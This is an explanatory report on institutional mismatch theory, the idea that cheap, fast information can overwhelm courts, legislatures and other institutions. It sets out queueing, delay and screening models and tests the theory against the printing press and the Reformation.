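# Institutional mismatch: can fast, cheap information overwhelm slow institutions and destabilise societies?

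## What the mismatch theory claims and where it comes from

Institutional mismatch theory is a family of ideas in sociology and political science about how courts, legislatures, newspapers and universities are affected when information becomes much faster and cheaper than it was when they took shape. In its strong form, the theory holds that these institutions fail to cope and that their failure destabilises society. Its parts come from several fields over about a century, and nobody has set them out as a single doctrine.

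The basic pattern appears in a story that the American social scientist Herbert Simon told in a 1971 talk, recounted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018). Whenever world events grew lively, the teletypes at a foreign office, which typed out incoming messages, fell behind. Officials saw this as a communications crisis and replaced the teletypes with line printers, which could print far more. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the others who had to read the dispatches could get through the larger pile. The change probably moved the bottleneck from the machines to the minister.

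In this report, an institution is a lasting body or set of rules, such as a court or a legislature, that takes in claims and issues decisions that others accept. Many social scientists use the word more widely. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, for instance, defined institutions as "stable, valued, recurring patterns of behavior" in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). Institutional mismatch is a gap between the speed, cost and volume of information an institution developed under and those it now faces. Social instability means unrest, violence or a breakdown of government that reaches beyond a single institution. A backlog does not count, and neither does a fall in trust on its own. This definition is deliberately strict because it is easy to treat overwhelmed courts as evidence that society is breaking down.

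### The five premises

The theory consists of five claims, each of which leans on the one before it:

1. Institutions suit particular information conditions. Their deadlines, staffing and procedures assume that information arrives at a certain speed, cost and volume.
2. Those conditions have changed through information-technology shocks, meaning rapid falls in the cost or delay of producing, copying or sending information.
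3. Institutions adapt more slowly than the conditions change.
4. The gap damages their performance, so that they decide late or badly, or their legitimacy, so that people stop accepting what they decide.
5. The damage destabilises society.

Few people doubt that copying and sending information has become vastly cheaper, but they disagree about the consequences. Rule and Besen (2008), in *The once and future information society*, traced the belief that information is remaking society back to Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte, French social theorists of the early nineteenth century. In that older version, knowledge would bring calm by replacing political conflict with authoritative, expert decisions. The same starting point has therefore supported forecasts of both order and disorder, and the fall in the cost of information does not by itself settle which is right.

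People agree that institutions tend to lag behind their surroundings, but disagree about which ones lag and by how much. Whether the lag does real damage to a given institution has to be judged case by case, on evidence. The most disputed claim is that damaged institutions make a society unstable, partly because most of the writers whose ideas make up the theory had something slightly different in mind.

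### Where the parts come from

In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn argued that inventions change material life first, and that the laws, customs and governments adjusted to the old conditions change later. He called this delay cultural lag. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes it as a period of disequilibrium before "social inventions" catch up with technical ones.

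Ogburn's most fully developed example was industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools and accidents were few, it made reasonable sense for courts to ask whose negligence had caused an injury. Factory machinery made injuries routine, but courts kept asking the same question one lawsuit at a time. An Ohio commission found an average delay of more than a year. In Illinois, only 53 percent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. By 1884 Germany had adopted a better system, in which employers owed compensation almost automatically, and American states took a generation to follow. Ogburn suggested that legislatures had a similar problem. Electing members by locality suited a country of isolated settlements, but the railroad, telegraph, telephone and newspaper had since eroded that isolation.

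He conceded that it was often a matter of opinion whether a legislature had fitted its surroundings at one date and not at another. He thought people could live through long periods of maladjustment, though less well than they otherwise might, and he did not predict disorder.

Huntington brought disorder into the theory in his work on Asia, Africa and Latin America after the Second World War. The US Defense Department counted 28 prolonged insurgencies under way in 1958 and 42 in 1965. American policymakers assumed that poverty caused such violence and that economic growth would cure it. Huntington instead blamed social change that outpaced political institutions. He argued that city life, schooling, industry and the mass media made people politically conscious, which led them to make demands and want a part in politics. The same changes weakened the traditional authorities that might once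 have contained them. Where parties, legislatures and bureaucracies grew too slowly to absorb these new participants, riots and coups followed.

This comes closer than any other founding text to saying that a lag destabilises society. But in Huntington's account, institutions lag behind the number of people making political demands. The mass media matter because they add to those people, not because they overload offices with paperwork.

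Huntington also thought that age generally made an organisation more adaptable rather than more brittle, since surviving one challenge prepares it for the next. In his hypothetical example, an organisation has a 50 percent chance of adjusting to its first challenge, 75 percent for the second and 87.5 percent for the third. But an organisation that has perfected its response to one type of problem may be "a victim of its past successes" when an entirely different type arrives. How well a centuries-old court or parliament adapts to cheap information therefore depends a good deal on whether the challenge is of a familiar kind.

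In a foreword to the 2006 edition of the book, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote that much of it had held up, but he noted that there was far more political disorder from 1945 to 1968 than from 1968 to 2006. He concluded that Huntington had, to some extent, described a problem of transition. Television, satellite broadcasting and the early internet all spread during the calmer period, so the comparison does not support a simple rule that more media means more disorder. Fukuyama also pointed to the Soviet Union, which Huntington had ranked with the United States and Britain for strong institutions. Fukuyama thought it collapsed because its people did not believe in its legitimacy.

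Ogburn and Huntington did not explain why information in particular should overwhelm an institution, but Simon did. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he argues that information uses up its recipients' attention, so a world rich in information is poor in attention, just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon invited his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them once they included their reading time.

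When sending messages becomes much cheaper, institutions still need as much time to read each one. Simon concluded that a new computer or department reduces an organisation's information overload only if it takes in more information than it gives out, which the foreign office's line printers do not. The economist Martin Shubik, speaking on the same panel, added that detail can overwhelm people as surely as quantity can. As Caulfield quotes him, it is easy to swindle unwary shareholders by sending them full accounts with footnotes they do not understand. Shubik also went further than Simon on the social consequences, wondering when the first riot would take place over a computer network, with a mob that did not need to gather in one street.

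The terms "fit" and "misfit" come mainly from environmental research. *The Problem of Fit between Ecosystems and Institutions* (Folke, Pritchard and colleagues, 2007), first written in 1997 for an international research programme, examines how ecosystems interact with the institutions that govern them. In *Matching Institutions and Ecosystems*, Young (2002) classifies misfits by cause, including technology. In his example, the rules for the North Atlantic fisheries worked well enough until the arrival of trawlers that could stay at sea for long periods, after which the same rules no longer protected the fish.

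Young's more useful contribution may be his explanation of why people leave such rules in place. Reform benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to achieve it, so each party is tempted to leave the work to others. Rules also become part of how people see themselves. A rancher with an old right to draw water from a river thinks of the water as his and will fight a change, even one that would leave everyone better off. Some rules fit badly from the start, so an institution that performs badly today may never have performed well. Promoters in the nineteenth-century American West pushed systems of land tenure that never suited the dry country, because they wanted enough settlers for statehood and high office for themselves.

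The environmental cases also show that institutions can change too quickly for what they manage. Elephants and oaks breed slowly and need steady policies over long periods. SARAS Institute's *Scale mismatches* (2020) observes that electoral and administrative terms of five or six years are difficult to align with such species.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa made speed itself the subject in *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005 and in English in 2013. As the philosopher Bart Zantvoort explains, Rosa distinguishes acceleration in technology, in the pace of life and in social change. The pace of life has sped up in correspondence, for example, where an email takes less time than a letter but people now send so many that they spend longer on it than before. Social change has sped up too. Until about 1800, ways of working changed over several generations. From then until about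 1970, a man typically chose one profession and kept it. Since then, people have changed jobs and even professions within a single working life. Rosa treats the three kinds of acceleration as a self-reinforcing loop.

Rosa argues that technology and the economy now change too quickly for democratic deliberation, which is slow, to steer them. Politics becomes reactive, and the result is what he calls a "frenetic standstill", in which everything moves but nothing fundamental changes. He and the political scientist William Scheuerman, who worked on the same theme, edited the reader *High-Speed Society*. It includes the historian Henry Adams's "A Law of Acceleration", the jurist Carl Schmitt's "The Motorized Legislator" and Rosa's own essay on a society out of step with itself. Rosa stresses burnout, alienation and political paralysis as symptoms, and he discusses catastrophe mainly as what will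 slow society down if nothing else does.

More recent writers have applied these ideas to digital media. In *Our Fragmenting World*, the archaeologist van der Leeuw (2019) argues that the digital revolution is undermining representative democracy, communities and the international order, mostly by speeding up existing trends. The former CIA analyst Martin Gurri makes a related argument about public trust in elites, while the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey blame how AI systems work more than their speed.

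### When slowness is the point

People often build delay into institutions on purpose. An appeal period gives the losing side time to find errors in a judgment and lets other judges review it away from the pressure of the trial. A second legislative chamber has different people read the same bill later, when the panic that produced it may have passed. A newspaper that waits for a second source loses some scoops but prints fewer falsehoods. Removing these delays to keep up with faster information would make judgments, laws and reporting worse.

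Simon learned a simple version of this from his father: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." A person who cannot answer a fast talker on the spot may find the flaw in the argument by the next day. Young saw a further danger in rules that bend too easily, since special interests can reshape them in the name of flexibility. He mentions the international agreement on the ozone layer as a partial way around the dilemma. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already regulates without sending the change back to each country for ratification. Larger commitments still need ratification.

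The political scientist Karl Deutsch, on the same 1971 panel as Simon, recommended slower action when the information is inconclusive. According to Caulfield, his example was that overpopulation deserved more urgency than climate change, because climate science was still unclear. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 1971, but it shows how a sound rule for handling uncertainty can postpone the response to a real problem. A long decision delay, the time between an event and an institution's response to it, is therefore not proof of a mismatch by itself, because it also matters what the institution does with the time.

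### The weakness of acceleration as an explanation

Rosa's theory is the most ambitious of these accounts and probably the hardest to test, partly because a rival explanation covers the same facts. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Frenetic Standstill* (2018) compares Rosa with Fukuyama, whose later work on political decay also describes institutions that have stopped adapting but explains them without technology. In Fukuyama's account, people follow the rules they grew up with and resist re-examining them. They also favour family and friends, so small elites tend to capture a society's institutions. These habits should make institutions rigid with or without modern technology. Zantvoort suspects that both explanations may be partly right. If so, we can infer very little about the cause from seeing a parliament move slowly while technology changes quickly.

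Timing is also a problem for the theory. Van der Leeuw cites the constitutional scholar Samuel Issacharoff on four troubles of modern democracy: declining parties, weak legislatures, loss of social cohesion and declining state competence. Van der Leeuw's own reading is that all four were under way before the digital revolution had noticeable effects. Technology may have made them worse, but we would then need to know how much and where.

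It is also unclear what Rosa would accept as a measurement. His three accelerations have no common unit, and changing jobs more often than one's grandfather did is a loose proxy for how fast a whole society changes. The standstill is even harder to test, because if both rapid change and its absence confirm the theory, it is difficult to think of an observation that would count against it.

Ogburn's older method needs stronger evidence, because he tried to date both when conditions changed and when the law caught up, and then count the years in between. He made a fair attempt at this for accident compensation, but for legislatures he offered only a suggestion, which he said needed further research.

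## How speed and volume could overwhelm an institution

To test the theory, we need a step-by-step account of how faster or cheaper information would damage a particular court or legislature. There are four plausible mechanisms. Submissions can arrive faster than officials can judge them. Officials can base corrections on outdated information. Weak submissions can become worth making because they take less money or effort. And the public can hear directly from people whom editors once filtered out. Any one of these can harm an institution without the others.

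### Overload

Overload means that submissions arrive faster than an institution can judge them. The simplest model of a queue has one clerk, cases that come in at random, and handling times that vary at random around an average. As long as the clerk can finish more cases than arrive, the average time from submission to decision is:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If the clerk can handle 100 cases a month and 90 arrive, the average case takes 0.1 month, or about three days. If 99 arrive, it takes a whole month. A ten percent rise in arrivals makes the wait ten times longer, even though the clerk is still keeping up, because cases come in bunches. With room for ten extra cases a month, the clerk soon clears the leftovers of a busy week, but with room for only one, clearing them may take most of a year. At 110 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by ten cases every month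 without limit.

These figures are long-run averages. An office that began with no backlog and received 99 cases a month would take years to reach the one-month wait. Still, the model suggests that an office can seem to be coping when it is close to serious trouble, and that a modest cut in arrivals can shorten waits a lot.

An institution's workload depends on how long each case takes as well as how many arrive. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) multiplies the number of submissions by the reviewer time each one needs and compares the result with the reviewer time available. Flooding can therefore be quantitative, when more submissions arrive, or qualitative, when each one becomes longer or more complicated. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European Patent Office applications, in which those with more claims (the numbered statements of what the inventor wants to protect) took longer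 to examine.

An overloaded institution may have no backlog, because reviewers can keep up by spending less time on each case. When promotions left patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. The institution may not notice the drop in quality, since it learns only about the errors it catches. For example, an office might receive 1,000 submissions, 100 of which contain an error, and catch 80 of the errors. If submissions and errors both double and hurried reviewers catch only 40 percent of the errors, the office still catches 80 but misses 120 instead of 20.

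How long extra staff can hold off overload depends on how quickly the load grows. Naito calculates that if it grows by 30 percent a year, doubling a fixed reviewing capacity would delay overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load would delay it by only 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. The arithmetic is correct, but Naito does not calibrate it to any real institution. A surge that levels off would also be much easier to handle than one that compounds.

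Variety can be a problem as well as volume. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, explained why with a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player represents the disturbances and picks a row of a table. The other represents the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and the regulator wants the same outcome every time. If no column contains the same outcome twice, each column can produce the desired outcome against only one row. With nine rows and three columns, a regulator who plays perfectly will still get at least three different outcomes.

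Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs a different response for each disturbance that requires different treatment. A benefits office with three standard decisions will mishandle some of its cases if they call for nine. Ashby also showed that a regulator's capacity to take in information limits how well it can regulate. Officials who don't have time to read the details of a case cannot fit their decision to those details.

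One response often suits many situations, so the law is easy to overstate. In an exercise by Ashby, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner, and the cellar holds only whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please any of them, because two drink sherry and the other drinks gin. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment just by increasing or decreasing its random movement. Similarly, a thousand copies of one petition may need only one answer.

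### Decision delay

A long decision delay can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one, as a short equation shows:

x'(t) = −k · x(t − d)

Here x is the gap between actual conditions and the institution's target, and x' is the rate at which the gap changes. The institution acts to close the gap with strength k, but it responds to the gap as it was d months ago.

Suppose a health ministry has long been 100 hospital beds short. Each month it adds half the beds that its latest figures show are missing, so k is 0.5. If the figures are four months old, the ministry adds 50 beds a month and ends the shortage in two months. But its figures still show a shortage of 100, so it keeps adding beds. By the end of month six it has 150 too many. Then it cuts beds for too long, and in the fourteenth month it is about 208 short, roughly twice the original shortage.

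Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out how the behaviour depends on k multiplied by d. If kd is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap closes smoothly. If it is between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the institution overshoots, but the swings die away. Above π/2, the swings grow. The ministry's kd is 2, so its swings grow. If its figures were two months old, kd would be 1, and the ministry would overshoot by 50 beds and then gradually settle.

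This does not clearly support the mismatch theory, because cheaper information should give the ministry fresher figures. Karl Deutsch, who sat on the 1971 panel with Simon, partly answers this objection in an account of government lag that Powell (1985) quotes in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*. Policymakers need time to notice a new situation, consult and decide. Their orders must then reach officials and citizens, who need time to change their habits. Better technology speeds up the noticing and the sending of orders, but probably does much less to speed up consultation or changes in habit.

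Fast news may raise k. If the public demands a forceful response to every alarming report, a government may react twice as strongly to information that is just as old, which doubles kd. Deutsch thought stronger corrections improved a government's chances of reaching its goal only up to a point, after which they could make things worse. A government with a long delay might therefore do better to take smaller steps. It could also try to predict where a problem is heading, which Deutsch called lead.

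The equation probably exaggerates the danger. Real governments receive some information within days and some after years, and *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that a system with such mixed delays is stable whenever the same system with a single delay equal to their average would be. A ministry's budget would also limit the size of its swings.

The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied similar reasoning to society as a whole in a 1973 lecture, shortly after a military coup ended his project to manage Chile's industry. According to the excerpts in Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer* (2013), he argued that any system needs time to settle after a disturbance. Institutions settle at a pace that suited past disturbances, but disturbances now come more often and in more forms. He called this a mismatch and concluded that "our institutions are in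 an unstable condition." He meant that institutions no longer settle, which is a weaker claim than the strong form of the theory. A tax code that legislators rewrite every year would fit his description without necessarily causing unrest.

### Loss of screening by cost

Screening by cost is the sorting that happens because making a submission takes effort or money. It is closely related to costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence developed for job markets. Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains that workers know more about their own productivity than employers do, so it can make sense for productive workers to prove theirs by getting formal education. This works if less productive workers find a degree so much harder to earn that getting one isn't worthwhile for them.

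The work needed to prepare a submission protects courts and journals by discouraging weak ones. Suppose a legal claim is worth $10,000 and costs $1,000 to prepare. A person with a 50 percent chance of winning can expect $5,000 on average and will file, while a person with a 5 percent chance can expect $500 and will not. If software cuts the cost of preparation to $20, both will file, and the court will have to sort out the weak claims that the cost used to deter.

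The effect on its decisions can be large even if its staff are as careful as before. Take a screener who is right 90 percent of the time on good and bad filings alike. Out of 100 filings, half of them good, the screener approves 45 of the 50 good ones and 5 of the 50 bad ones, so 90 percent of the approvals are correct. Now suppose that cheap drafting adds 900 bad filings, so that only one filing in twenty is good:

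| | Half the filings are good | One in twenty is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good filings | 50 | 50 |
| Bad filings | 50 | 950 |
| Good filings approved | 45 | 45 |
| Bad filings approved | 5 | 95 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 90% | 32% |

For 90 percent of approved filings to be good again, the screener would have to reject about 99.5 percent of the bad ones. The example is also generous in assuming that the screener can read ten times as many filings without becoming less accurate. Rejections, however, become more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 rejected filings are good, compared with 5 of 50 before. The damage is therefore greatest where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection.

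The best measurements of lost screening come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied Freelancer.com, a large online freelance marketplace. Employers there would pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, until language models arrived. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information about ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Both figures are simulated rather than observed, so they depend on the model's assumptions.

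Institutions can find other ways to sort applicants. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI cover letter tool that the same platform gave to some of its workers. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer called back fell by 52 percent. Employers turned instead to workers' past jobs on the platform, which are much harder to fake. This helps workers who already have a record, and presumably makes it harder for good newcomers to get hired.

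Making text easier to produce does not always make screening worse. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model hiring and entrepreneurs' pitches, and find that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. It might decrease them by, for instance, helping an able engineer who writes poorly in the employer's language. The effort and expense of a submission used to keep out some good applicants too, including people who could not afford a lawyer. A surge in court filings may therefore come partly from people with good claims, and to that extent it is a benefit, even though it gives the court more work.

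Science relied on a similar filter. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that writing a plausible paper used to take enough expertise and labour to keep out many unreliable ones. AI has made papers easier to write, but checking them still takes a lot of work.

### Loss of gatekeeping

Gatekeepers, such as newspaper editors and broadcasters, decide what reaches the public. When anyone can publish without going through them, an institution may lose support even if it receives no more submissions than before and decides them just as well.

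Rival accounts of an institution's decisions can overwhelm it by weakening its authority. A court's authority depends partly on the losing side accepting that the judgment was fair. If editors once gave most people the same summary of a trial, and people now choose among dozens, some will read only that the judge was corrupt. Some of the rival accounts will be false, and others will be true ones that editors would have left out.

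Trust in an institution can also fall because its failures become easier to see. Imagine an agency that makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets ten badly wrong. If newspapers find out about one, the public hears one bad story. If victims can publish their own accounts and eight do, the public hears eight. A reasonable citizen might wrongly conclude that the agency had become worse, but would also have a better idea of how many serious mistakes it makes. Falling trust may therefore be a more accurate judgment rather than a sign of damage, and exposure may push the agency to make fewer mistakes.

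Beer would have welcomed some of this. He thought education and the communications media narrowed what people could know, and he wanted new channels of communication for citizens and governments. Whether losing gatekeepers harms an institution depends a good deal on what they kept out.

### Four predictions

If these mechanisms are at work, they should leave traces that a historian or an economist could look for.

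The timing prediction is that trouble appears in each place after the technology arrives there. If cheap filing overwhelms courts, for example, courts in regions that got filing software early should slow down before courts in regions that got it late. It would count against the prediction if trouble began before the technology arrived, or if it struck every region at once although the technology spread unevenly.

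The queue model makes it hard to test whether new technology overwhelms institutions. An office with plenty of spare capacity shows almost no strain until arrivals approach its limit, and then it deteriorates quickly. Two regions with the same growth in filings could therefore run into trouble years apart. Researchers need to know how much spare capacity each office had beforehand, or they could attribute any delay between the technology's arrival and the trouble to spare capacity. They also need to account for other differences between places, because new technology often arrives first in large, rich cities.

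The exposure prediction is that institutions with open intake, a duty to respond and fixed human capacity fail first, because overload requires all three. A publisher that can discard manuscripts unread has little or no queue. Naito points out that a hospital using AI to help its own doctors with diagnosis largely controls its caseload. Software can check some submissions, such as mathematical proofs in a formal language, so human capacity does not limit how many of these can be processed. Patent offices, courts and academic peer review lack these protections. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

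If closed or selective institutions deteriorated as early and as badly as open ones, that would be evidence against the exposure prediction, but it would not rule out every mechanism. A parliament can lose its gatekeepers without receiving any more letters, so falling trust in parliaments is weak evidence of overload.

According to the repair prediction, performance recovers once the institution restores its capacity, speed or screening. The remedy should match the mechanism. More reviewers should shorten a queue, and more up-to-date figures should steady a policy that swings back and forth. Friction, which is a fee, limit, identity check or wait added to reduce submissions, should restore some of the lost screening. After the European Patent Office began charging fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims per application but kept the same breadth of protection.

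If a court regains its former ratio of judges to cases and still performs badly, something other than overload is probably wrong. A relapse after recovery is harder to interpret, because if the caseload keeps growing at a compound rate, a real recovery could last only a few years. A shorter queue is also weak evidence of recovery if a fee has driven away good claims along with bad ones, so a fair test has to look at the quality of decisions as well as their speed. Even a full recovery would not show that technology had caused the problem, because hiring judges also helps a court that is short of them after a budget cut.

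The escalation prediction is that failure inside institutions leads to social instability. None of the four mechanisms produces this by itself. The queue model gives a waiting time, and the screening example gives a rate of mistaken approvals. For delays or mistaken approvals to lead to a riot, many people must depend on the failing institution, have no good substitute, blame the authorities rather than their opponents or bad luck, and be able to act together.

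Evidence against the idea that institutional failure escalates into unrest would include long failures without unrest, unrest that came before the failure, or unrest that was just as common where institutions had coped. Ogburn's example of the accident courts is mild evidence against it, because people lived with the lag for a generation.

The other three predictions can all hold even if the escalation prediction fails. Suppose that software for drafting small claims reaches one state in January and its neighbour in July. Waiting times in small-claims courts rise in the first state in spring and in the second in autumn, but they don't rise in appeal courts that choose their own cases. Some claimants settle, go to private arbitration or give up. Each state then hires more clerks and charges a modest fee, and the delays shrink. This would be strong evidence that cheap information can overwhelm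 a court, but not that it destabilises society.

Unrest can also follow a new technology without any institution failing first. In the riot over a computer network that Martin Shubik imagined, people only needed to be able to find one another. If a new medium simply makes protests easier to organise, places that adopt it early may see more unrest afterwards, just as they would if it had overwhelmed their institutions. A researcher who attributes the unrest to institutional failure therefore has to show that the institution deteriorated after the medium arrived and before the unrest began.

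### Could the theory turn out to be false?

A sceptic may object that nothing could refute the theory, because people can call any trouble a mismatch. They can say that a slow parliament has fallen behind, and that the pace of events has made a fast one reactive. This criticism seems right for the loose version of the theory, as it did for Rosa's "frenetic standstill".

The mathematics doesn't answer the objection. Ashby noted that his law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a statement about how one can arrange a table. The queue formula and the screening arithmetic are also true whatever happens in the world. Observation can, however, refute the claims that a particular court resembles the model and that this resemblance explains the court's problems.

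That claim becomes testable if researchers measure the mismatch separately from the harm it is supposed to cause. They could measure the number of submissions per reviewer, the hours each submission takes to review, the age of the information officials use, and the share of submissions that have merit. They would then predict which institutions should fail, where, and within how many years, and what should repair them. An institution that did well despite a large mismatch would count against the theory. So would one that collapsed without a mismatch, if the theory claims to explain that kind of collapse.

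This is easier to do for future cases than for past ones. Nobody measured the spare capacity of a sixteenth-century church court, and anyone who studies the printing press already knows that religious wars followed. People also tend to discuss historical cases because something dramatic happened, and they rarely mention the towns that acquired a new technology and stayed calm, although a fair test needs both.

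## The printing press and the Reformation

Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz. In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor in the small university town of Wittenberg, attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, which buyers hoped would shorten their punishment for sins. His protest grew into the Reformation, which split western Christianity, and more than a century of religious wars followed. Gurri is one of several writers who liken the present to those wars. The comparison supports the mismatch theory only if printing caused some of the damage, which historians have long debated.

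### Cheap copies and Luther's pamphlets

Printing spread the cost of preparing a text over many copies. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Italy paid 3 florins to set every 20 pages of Plato's dialogues in type, and printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe could charge 1 florin to copy 20 pages once. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold 2017, preliminary draft) gives these figures. The printer also had to pay for paper and press work, but printing probably became cheaper than copying after a fairly small number of sales.

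In an article for LSE, Dittmar and Seabold estimate that book prices fell steadily by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7 percent after adjusting for differences in content and format. At 2.4 percent a year, prices halve about every 29 years and fall by roughly 91 percent in a century. The shock was slow, and bishops and town councils had decades to notice it.

Presses opened quickly and often failed. Printing reached more than two hundred European cities within a few decades (Fourie, *What is an Incunabulum?*), but Dittmar and Seabold count only 83 with an active firm in 1500. Pettegree (2017) explains in *Print and the Reformation* that early printers produced too many copies of the same medieval bestsellers, and most went bankrupt. The survivors relied on large institutions, and their best customer was the Catholic Church, which bought service books, sermons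 and indulgence certificates. The certificates were ideal work because each one filled a single side of a sheet and the client paid cash.

Luther's short, cheap pamphlets in German gave printers a new product to sell to local readers. In the three years after his Ninety-Five Theses, the list of objections that began the dispute, he published 65 original works, about half of them less than eight pages long. A printer in another city needed only one copy to reset the text and could have his own version on sale in two days. By April 1521, when Luther appeared before the imperial assembly at Worms, printers had produced 615 editions of his works.

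The Reformation greatly increased printing in Wittenberg, where printers published 123 books between 1502 and 1516 and at least 2,721 between 1517 and 1546. Some printers were simply seeking profit. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig had printed the instructions for the indulgence campaign that offended Luther, but in 1519 he agreed to send his son to Wittenberg with a supply of good type.

### The Church's slow reply

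In 1515, before the Reformation began, Pope Leo X ordered printers everywhere to get approval from a bishop or inquisitor before publishing anything. Offenders faced a fine, the burning of their books and excommunication. But Rome relied on local authorities to enforce the order, and in Germany these were often city councils and princes with interests of their own. In 1521 Nuremberg's council pressed its printers to stop publishing Lutheran tracts, but it later adopted the Reformation under popular pressure.

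Theologians usually settled disputes through a disputation, a formal debate before learned judges. Luther debated the Catholic theologian Johann Eck at Leipzig in the summer of 1519, and the two sides asked the universities of Erfurt and Paris to decide who had won. Erfurt declined. The Paris theologians published their condemnation of Luther in April 1521, almost two years after the debate and in the same month he appeared at Worms.

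The pope took even longer. In June 1520, more than two and a half years after the theses, Leo issued a bull, or papal decree, threatening to excommunicate Luther unless he recanted within sixty days. Luther burned a copy that December, and Leo excommunicated him in January 1521. Rome did not issue its first general Index of Prohibited Books, a list of works Catholics were forbidden to read, until 1559.

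Some of Rome's delay in acting against Luther was deliberate, so the slowness of the institution does not fully explain it. The emperor Maximilian died in January 1519, and Luther's ruler, Frederick of Saxony, was one of the seven princes who would elect his successor. Pope Leo X did not want to offend Frederick, and a faster procedure would not have removed this reason to wait.

Overload does not fit well either, because nobody in Rome had to answer each of the 615 editions. Loss of gatekeeping fits better, because people could read Luther's case, or hear a preacher read it aloud, long before the Church reached a verdict. When the verdict arrived, it competed for attention with his replies. Printers were often willing to sell both. Johan Knappe of Erfurt, for example, published works by Luther and the papal bull against him.

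### Did presses make cities Protestant?

*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) uses data on 756 cities in central and western Europe, including whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. By 1600, 30 percent of the cities with an early press were Protestant, compared with 35 percent of the others, so the raw figures do not support the idea that printing spread Protestantism. But printers favoured large cities, university towns and the seats of bishops, where the Church tended to be strong, so this comparison does not separate the influence of the press from that of the Church.

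Rubin then controlled for population, bishops, universities, trade and location, including distance from Wittenberg and from Zurich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. With these controls, cities with an early press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600. They were no more likely to be Protestant in 1530, although one would expect the effect to be largest at the start.

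Controls can only remove measured differences, and Rubin had no figures for each city's literacy rate before printing arrived. He therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affected whether a city got a press but had no other influence on its religion. Printing spread outwards from Mainz because the first printers were Gutenberg's partners and apprentices, and a small circle kept the recipe for casting metal type secret. All else being equal, a city twice as far away was about 12 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500.

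The method uses only the differences in printing that this distance predicts. By this estimate, an early press made a city more likely to be Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. In the published version, Rubin (2014), the estimated effect in 1600 is at least 29 points.

The jump in the 1530 estimate from roughly zero to 52 points calls for some caution. Rubin argues that the earlier estimates were too low because the Church was strong in the places that attracted printers. The jump could also arise if distance from Mainz affected religion other than through printing, perhaps because Mainz was the seat of a powerful archbishop. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or was growing, which makes such an effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. When he used a different statistical technique,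 the estimates were weaker, and the one for 1600 was slightly negative and statistically insignificant.

The estimates also cover less of Europe than the full set of 756 cities. Rubin had to drop countries where every city had the same religion, because they had no religious differences for the method to explain. The 1530 estimate uses only 200 cities. It leaves out Italy, which stayed Catholic even though it was one of the first countries where printing flourished. The results therefore concern the effect of a press in religiously divided regions, mostly in the German lands. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, similarly doubt that historians can safely apply the German pattern elsewhere.

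### Competition among printers

Rubin compared cities that had a press with cities that did not. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, asked whether the number of competing printers mattered too. According to their 2017 draft, they studied 191 German-speaking cities and used software to classify religious publications as Protestant or Catholic from the wording of their titles, which were often long. When they tested the software on authors whose religion was already known, it was right 86 percent of the time.

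Dittmar and Seabold compared cities in the same region and found that those with two or more printers in the decade before Luther's theses published about 265 more Protestant works between 1518 and 1554 than those with only one. They found no clear difference in Catholic output. They suggest that city contracts may help explain the pattern. Most city councils opposed the reformers at first, and each typically gave its official printing to one firm. A city's only printer might lose that income by publishing Luther, while in a city with several printers, those without council work had less to lose.

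Cities with more competition among printers may already have been more open to new ideas, so Dittmar and Seabold looked at printers who died between 1508 and 1517. A master printer's death weakened his firm and could break up the price-fixing agreements he had joined, which made it easier for new firms to enter. The timing of these deaths had nothing to do with Luther, so the extra competition they caused was close to random. Each death was associated with roughly one more firm, and each additional firm made a city 13 to 18 percentage points more likely to pass a given level of Protestant output. But the deaths also seem to have increased Catholic printing, so competition may have helped both sides.

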